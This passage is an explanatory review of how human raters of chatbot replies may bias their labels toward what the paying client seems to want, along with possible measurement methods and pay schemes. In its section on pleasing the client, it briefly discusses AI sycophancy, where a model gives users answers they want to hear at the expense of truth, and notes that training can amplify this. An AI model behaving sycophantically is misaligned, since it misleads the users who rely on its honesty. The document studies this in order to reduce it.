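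By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs of scores in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The PRISM figure probably overstates inconsistency, because the researchers matched pairs mainly by their prompts, and only 65 of the 136 pairs also had identical replies. Someone who gives a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same question 40 has not contradicted themselves.

The researchers then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all the same. They judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. One person had scored the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. They attributed another 14 to preferences that people had formed on the spot. For instance, one person scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model at 87 and then 54, and a reader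 could see that answer as either balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, and one to a real opinion that hadn't yet settled.

These categories are the researchers' interpretations. They sorted cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classed as "no real preference". They also selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the percentages don't describe raters in general. But scores of 10, 50 and 100 for one greeting are hard to explain as a considered opinion.

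The PluriHarms comparisons are stronger evidence that wording matters. Two prompts were requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, worded in slightly different technical language. About 24% of people rated them more than 30 points apart, and one person gave 100 to one and 0 to the other. The average ratings were 80 and 65, so many people seem to have reacted to the wording in the same direction. A reward model could learn a shared reaction like this, just as it could learn a shared guess about the client.

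The paper claims that removing the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%, which could mean 17 changes among about 91 prompts or the combined 28 among about 150. In the second case, removing the inconsistent annotators would account for only 17 changes among the 150 prompts, or 11%.

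The flips happened because the more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, by an average of 13 points. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is associated with leniency. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as child harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. The scale's upper limit could explain part of the pattern, because people who rate most of a theme at or near 100 have little room to vary.

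Two annotators might rank ten prompts in the same order, five from a harmful theme and five from a mild one. The lenient annotator gives the harmful prompts 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the mild ones 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The strict annotator would add 30 points to every score but can't go above 100, so they give the harmful prompts 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. On the harmful theme, the inconsistency ratio is about 0.20 for the lenient annotator and about 0.03 for the strict one, even though neither has contradicted themselves.

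Comparing each person with their own random sets doesn't remove the ceiling effect, because those sets include mild prompts, on which the strict annotator's ratings can still vary. For the same reason, the strict annotator looks less consistent than the lenient one on the mild theme (0.33 against 0.20). The ceiling can therefore explain the link between strictness and consistency only if most themes are harmful enough to push strict annotators' ratings to the top of the scale, and even then it might explain only part of the link.

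The measure also treats careful distinctions as inconsistency. Two prompts about privacy may deserve very different ratings, and an annotator who notices the difference will score worse than one who gives everything about privacy a 70. So the remaining annotators may not have been better judges of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering this way would improve a reward model.

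The study shows that some ratings are unstable. It does not show requester-pleasing, because it had no information about what annotators thought the researchers wanted. An annotator determined to please may be very consistent. Someone who decides on the first day that the client wants to catch as much harm as possible, and rates accordingly, would pass the study's tests easily. Removing inconsistent annotators would then increase that person's influence on the labels.

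### Strain as another shared influence

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise a different concern. They suggest that raters who spend months reading distressing material under pressure may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If many raters work in the same conditions, this preference could end up in the reward model.

In their model, if a fraction f of labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting reply by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, it rises by 3 percentage points. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this increase, even if the raters never influence one another.

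Raters who work in similar conditions also provide less information than their numbers suggest. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number of independent raters is

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48.

This calculation also applies to raters who share a guess about what the client likes. If a developer has 1,000 raters at five firms, and each firm's raters share a different guess, the developer's estimate of the average preference could be much less precise than it thinks. If raters at all five firms share the same guess, the estimate will also be wrong.

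Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot replies. Their planned pilot would measure how three versions of one open model respond to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness. It could test whether their measures of comforting language work, but not whether tired raters caused that language.

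Strain is also different from requester-pleasing. A distressed rater who chooses the comforting reply may sincerely prefer it, and would choose it even if the client had no opinion. Timing would often help distinguish the two, because the effects of strain should build up as raters read more distressing material, while the effects of a new guess about what the client wants should appear soon after the guidelines change or a reviewer complains.

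The audit plan could confuse strain with requester-pleasing in one place. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to shift together around changes such as new guidelines, but raters who were trying to follow the new guidelines, or to guess the reasons for them, would do the same. They propose controlling for guideline changes, which would help isolate strain but would also remove the shifts that someone looking for requester-pleasing would want to study.

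### Pleasing the client and flattering the user

AI researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to produce answers that users want to hear at the expense of the truth. Requester-pleasing is similar, but it involves a rater trying to please the company that pays for the labels rather than a model pleasing its user.

Raters may still contribute to sycophancy. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that replies that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Shapira and colleagues then showed mathematically how training can amplify this kind of bias.

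A rater could favour an agreeable reply because they share the user's opinion, because agreement reads well, or because they think the developer wants satisfied customers. Only the last reason would be requester-pleasing, and a label of "reply A better" doesn't show which reason the rater had. The studies that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe link sycophancy to agreement between the reply and the user, not to raters' beliefs about the developer. Coyne leaves open whether sycophancy comes partly from developers' confusion about what they want raters to do.

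If there is a link, it could make a chatbot either more or less sycophantic. Raters whose guidelines repeatedly praise friendly, supportive replies might reward flattery they privately find tiresome. The rater with the short story had read months of warnings against flattery and marked down praise the writer had earned. Enough labels like that would make a chatbot less sycophantic but also less fair, and a developer that tested only for flattery would record an improvement.

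## Ways to measure and reduce requester-pleasing

To measure requester-pleasing, a client has to change what raters believe it wants and see whether their labels change too.

### A bounding test for labels

A client can adapt the opposite cues that de Quidt and colleagues used in their economic experiments. Suppose it wants to know whether raters really prefer the cool reply to the short story (A) to the warm one (B). It gives 900 raters the usual guidelines and randomly divides them into three groups of 300. One group also reads, "We expect that raters who see this message will choose A more often than they normally would." Another group reads the same sentence about B, and the third reads nothing extra. Each rater judges the pair once. With invented numbers, the results might be:

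| Message | Share choosing A |
|---|---|
| Client expects more choices of A | 66% |
| No message | 58% |
| Client expects more choices of B | 47% |

If the two messages push raters to either side of their honest answer, between 47% and 66% would choose A with nobody to please. Without the test, the client would have seen only the 58% and concluded that raters prefer the cool reply. That conclusion may be wrong, because the range includes 50%. If the range had started at 54%, a majority would have preferred the cool reply at every point in it.

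The test also gives a rough estimate of the push, d, which can't be estimated from labels alone. On the scale of reward scores, the gap between the two cued groups is ln(66/34) − ln(47/53), or about 0.78. If the two messages are equally strong, each has an effect of about 0.39.

As in the original experiments, both messages are honest, because the client does expect each one to shift some choices.

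The test assumes that the real cue, the one already in the guidelines and reviewers' comments, is no stronger than the planted ones. Suppose the guidelines leave raters 80% sure that the client likes cool replies, a strength of 0.6 in the earlier model, while the planted message has a strength of only 0.4. Raters who read that the client expects more choices of B then combine the two signals:

(0.6 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.26.

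They are still 63% sure that the client likes cool replies. Every group leans toward A, so the honest share is below the whole range.

A client can check for this problem by asking each group which reply it thinks the client prefers. When De Quidt and colleagues asked a similar question in their unpaid effort task, 73% of people who had read no cue already thought the researchers wanted hard work, and the strong "harder" cue raised that share by only 4 percentage points. In their task about money now or later, 62% of those who had read the strong cue for a lower answer still thought the researchers wanted a higher one. If most raters in the B group still think the client prefers A, the client should use a stronger message or distrust the range.

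Raters who defy the message are a smaller worry. They make the range too narrow, but when de Quidt and colleagues corrected for defiance in two tasks, each end moved by about one percentage point.

The main drawback is that the test uses up labels, because the client shouldn't train a model on the 600 answers it has deliberately influenced. And 300 raters per group is a small sample. With sampling error included, the invented range widens to roughly 41% to 71%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, the client would need nearly 1,600 raters in each. Raters who share a chat room may also compare messages, so the client should either give everyone on a team the same message, which would require still more raters, or use people who don't talk to each other.

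The most useful version would also vary whether annotators expect review. Half of each group would know that their pay for this item was guaranteed, and the other half would expect the usual check. If results ranged from 54% to 60% under guaranteed pay but from 40% to 72% under review, that would suggest that fear of rejection matters more than goodwill.

### Asking raters afterwards

Asking raters after the job what they thought the client wanted would be much cheaper, but *The good-subject effect* gives reason not to rely on their answers. None of its participants admitted knowing the hypothesis, although they had heard it beforehand, and Nichols and Maner concluded that such questions may not detect what participants know.

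Such questions worked somewhat better in Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, where telling respondents the hypothesis made them more likely to pick it from a list. But those respondents had learned it openly from the researchers, while Nichols and Maner's had heard it from someone who wasn't supposed to tell them. A rater who has inferred the client's taste from the guidelines has no reason to hide that, but admitting that it led them to choose the cool reply would mean admitting to bad work, at least if the instructions asked for an honest opinion.

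So "Which reply do you think the client preferred?" is a better question than "Did you try to please the client?" It works best for comparing groups, as in the bounding test. Using it to exclude individual raters would remove people who noticed the client's preference but ignored it, while missing those who followed the preference and didn't say so.

Raters may also be unable to explain their choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), participants compared pairs of AI responses, and the researchers secretly swapped four of each participant's choices. Of the 50 participants, 39 noticed none of the swaps. The paper rules out demand characteristics as the cause but allows that some participants may have noticed a swap without objecting, which could itself be a form of deference.

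A questionnaire can also miss whatever its designers didn't think to ask about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with the ratings they gave. Length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings, but the survey hadn't asked about it. A response one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points higher.

### Asking for two answers

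If a rater prefers a warm reply but expects the client to prefer a cool one, a single label can't record both preferences. The client could instead ask two questions: "Which reply do you think is better?" and "Which reply do you think we would choose?" It could also ask raters to predict other raters' choices. The client can then use the predictions of its own choice if it wants its house style applied, or the raters' own views if it wants independent opinions.

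Separate answers also let the client pay for each one differently. The client can find out what its own staff would choose, so it can reward accurate predictions of their choices. It would pay a fixed amount for the rater's own view, whatever that was.

Researchers have often asked people to predict other workers' answers, and the results are mixed. Chung, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, randomly assigned 1,960 MTurk workers to different versions of a task with ambiguous photographs of faces. Some workers labelled the emotion "as you think", while others imagined 100 crowdworkers choosing a label and estimated which one most would pick. The researchers checked how well the answers matched the spread of opinion among 50 other workers.

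When workers could give only one label, predicting others' labels was no more accurate than giving their own view. Predicting helped when they could tick every label that others might choose. Those answers matched the performance of ordinary single labels with 40% fewer workers and 21.4% less working time, although each answer took about 30% longer. Each worker saw only one version of the task, so the experiment can't show how often a person's own view differed from their prediction.

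Other studies asked the same person for both their own answer and a prediction of other people's answers. In *Swayed by Friends or by the Crowd?* (2011), MTurk workers chose between products or films and then predicted which one others would choose. The three workers with the most accurate predictions won $5 or $10, 50 or 100 times the basic payment. The researchers thought the second question would also disguise the purpose of the first, because workers would assume the study was about how similar people think they are to others. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), workers voted on factual questions, such as which country had the most people, and then predicted how common each answer would be.

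*LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju) came closer to addressing sincerity by comparing workers' opinions on a topic with the labels they gave to text about it. None of these studies asked workers to predict the requester's own answer, which would reveal requester-pleasing most directly.

The drawback of asking raters for both their own view and their prediction of the client's is that it makes every rater think about the client. Raters may also change one answer so that the two look consistent. To check, the client could give half the raters the usual single question. Suppose 60% of them choose the cool reply, while in the other half only 45% choose it as their own view and 75% predict that the client would. The single label then probably mixes raters' own views with their predictions, though some raters may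 still be adjusting the answer marked as their own to suit the client.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum tries to avoid penalising dissenters by comparing each answer's popularity with the popularity that raters expected. Each rater gives their own answer and estimates what share of the others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

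where the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 40 of 100 raters choose the warm reply and 60 choose the cool one, but everyone had predicted that only 25 would choose the warm one. The warm answer scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, and the cool answer scores ln(60/75), or −0.22, even though most raters chose it. Under agreement-based pay, the cool answer would have earned more.

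It may seem that raters should now just pick whatever they think is underrated. The scheme relies on a fact about how people estimate opinion, which is that someone who likes the warm reply will usually expect more people to like it than someone who doesn't. Say that raters who prefer the warm reply expect 45% of others to agree, while those who prefer the cool one expect only 30% to choose warm. If each rater treats their own estimate as exact and expects everyone else to be honest, they expect these scores:

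| Rater's own preference | Expected score for "warm" | Expected score for "cool" |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | +0.22 | −0.13 |
| Cool | −0.12 | +0.07 |

Both kinds of rater expect to do best by telling the truth, including the rater who knows that the warm reply will lose.

The calculation depends on raters starting from the same background beliefs and on the others answering honestly. It also needs a fairly large group for the actual shares to be meaningful. Even under these conditions, a small bonus may not be enough. An extra five cents for honesty will not sway a rater who faces the 40-cent threshold in the earlier example.

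There is less evidence that the scheme works than its reputation suggests. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 ways of paying people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers, and advised against using them in practice yet. Most are too complicated to explain to the people they are supposed to motivate. Prelec himself suggested leaving out the explanation and assuring people that honesty would earn them the most.

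Most tests of the truth serum did that, so they mainly show what happens when people believe that honesty pays. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it seems to work fairly well. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people giving real money donated 44% of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, but a similar group told that truthful answers paid more said 47%. In a study by Barrage and Lee, 40% of students voted for a donation when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. The assurance lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and a simple warning about the bias worked equally well.

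These experiments reduced the wish to look generous, which is similar to requester-pleasing but not the same. A rater who wants to please the client might also respond to the assurance because it shows that the client wants honesty. That would be a good outcome, but the formula would have contributed little to it.

There is some evidence that the scoring works on its own. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. They weren't told that honesty paid, but they could see their scores, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented names as they went on.

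The assurance that honest answers earn the most can also be false. It is true only if the assumptions hold, and Lehmann cites a study in which they didn't. Contract raters, who do the same work for months, might well find this out and trust the client less.

### Paying for answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction is an attempt to improve on agreement-based pay by paying raters according to how well their answers help predict another rater's. For example, if only 20% of papers are usually good and one reviewer likes a paper, a second reviewer becomes more likely to like it, and the payment rule accounts for that change. In the original version, the client must know what raters believed beforehand and how they revise those beliefs, but clients rarely know this.

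*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents both the truth serum and agreement-based pay as ways to get truthful subjective answers for RLHF. Lehmann's review is much less favourable to agreement-based pay. Under such pay, a rater who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph will earn more by writing "lynx", because others will write that.

Peer prediction can also reward false reports. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which MTurk workers repeatedly played a very simple version that showed them the possible payments. They soon settled on false reports that paid more than the truth, while workers on fixed pay were more honest. This is close to a worst case, because cheating was easy and honest reporting took no effort. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee had a more encouraging result with a related betting scheme, which they fully explained to participants.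 It made them work harder for information than flat pay did, but in a second study people said they understood the task less well under the scheme.

Researchers are now trying to relax the assumptions. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train AI models, calls the assumption of shared prior beliefs unrealistic and proves that the method can work without it if the pool is large and diverse. The proof doesn't show whether human raters would understand the method.

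How a client converts scores into pay also matters. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) used a simplified truth serum and gave a $5 "Honesty bonus" to the top 10% of scorers. An annotator trying to win such a bonus may prefer a risky answer to one with a better average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) found that when pay doesn't rise linearly with the score, no existing peer prediction scheme naturally guarantees honesty without strong assumptions. The paper proposes one that does for questions with two possible answers.

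A more basic problem is that peer prediction may pay raters for requester-pleasing. It rewards agreement beyond chance, and raters who have read the same guidelines can reach that agreement by answering according to the client's taste, if they expect each other to do the same.

### Simpler changes to the task

In the earlier model, a rater has no financial reason to misreport if an opinion can't lead to a rejection. Guaranteeing pay on questions of judgment is therefore a much more direct remedy than a truth serum. The drawback is that raters might get careless and stop reading the replies. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders found fewer mistakes when they knew they would be paid for finding one.

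Factual checks can address some requester-pleasing. As *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, preference comparisons usually have no "true label", but raters can still answer factual questions about what a reply said. A client can grade those answers without grading the raters' opinions.

Some subjective tasks also contain clear cases. For *D3CODE* (2024), researchers asked people to rate how offensive 40 messages were and included five that were undeniably inoffensive. They removed anyone who failed one. These questions reveal little about where the researchers would draw the line in a hard case. However, someone who marks everything "not offensive at all" will pass. The rule is also strict, since a careful person with a 2% chance of slipping on each question has about a 10% chance of failing at least one.

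*Ruddit* (2021) encouraged annotators to follow their instincts about offensive comments, but discarded all the work of anyone who scored below 70% on gold questions. The two are compatible if the gold questions were clear-cut, but workers who don't know how clear-cut they are may still decide that following their instincts is risky.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) argues for encouraging annotators' own beliefs when a project aims to capture a range of views. Such a project can't sensibly measure quality by agreement among annotators. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) makes the same point about annotators' lived experience, and suggests judging the quality of their reasons instead. That might move requester-pleasing from the labels to the reasons, since annotators can also write reasons the requester would like.

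An "unsure" or "no difference" option helps when a weak hint about the client's preference would otherwise decide the answer. Suppose that 35 of 100 raters prefer the cool reply, 35 prefer the warm one and 30 see no difference. If those 30 must choose and all pick the cool reply because the client seems to prefer it, it wins by 65 to 35. If they can answer "no difference", the two replies tie. However, the client gets fewer usable comparisons, and some raters will pick "unsure" to save time or avoid trouble. The client should pay the same for that answer but may want to look into raters who give it constantly. *D3CODE* offered a narrower option, "I do not understand this message", which does not cover raters who understand the message but have no opinion about it.

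Hiding which reply came from the client's chatbot is cheaper still, since removing names and randomising the order costs almost nothing. It guards against the kind of favouritism found in Bangalore. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reviews research showing that a label such as "AI-generated" can change people's opinion of identical content. Hiding the source won't help if raters recognise the chatbot by its style, and it does nothing about a known taste for cool replies, whoever wrote them.

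### Whether to tell raters the purpose

Most workers in Huang and colleagues' survey wanted to know what a question was for when they were unsure how to answer it. Explaining the purpose may improve their judgment, but it may also reveal which answer the requester wants.

Studies differ in how much they tell annotators. The consent form for *LOKI* (2024), a benchmark for detecting synthetic media, stated that some of the material came from algorithms and that knowing this might influence annotators' judgment. For *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), researchers told workers only that they were doing a data labelling task, not that they were being compared with GPT. The researchers wanted to reproduce a typical job, which suggests that workers are normally told little about their tasks.

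*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) varied what workers knew about the purpose of their task, which was to mark the centres of cells in images. Those who learned of a meaningful purpose were no more accurate than those who learned nothing. Accuracy fell only in the "shredded" condition, where people believed that the researchers would discard their work. The correct location of a cell doesn't depend on what the labels are for, so this is weak evidence about questions of taste. But it suggests that clients shouldn't expect a sense of purpose to make raters more careful.

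A reasonable compromise is to tell raters how their labels will be used but not what result the client expects. A client could say that the labels will train a chatbot to comment on people's writing, and that it wants each rater's own opinion. It needn't say that the last version flattered users, or that it hopes raters will prefer the less warm reply. If the client wants raters to apply a particular standard, such as a rule that praise must be earned, it should state it openly instead of leaving them to work it out from its complaints.

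Telling raters only what a product is for can still change their answers. Raters who hear that a chatbot is for children will probably mark more jokes as unsuitable. If the chatbot really is for children, those labels are better, because suitability depends on the audience. To check whether raters also pick up unwanted hints, the client could tell a random half of them the purpose and ask all of them which reply they think the client prefers. If the informed raters agree with each other much more than the rest do, they are getting hints about the client's preferences from the description, beyond the intended use.

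Requesters can withhold some details until the work is finished, such as which of two chatbots belonged to the client, but they need to disclose others beforehand. For example, a rater who objects to training a chatbot for the military needs to know that this is the job before accepting it, even if knowing changes some of the labels.
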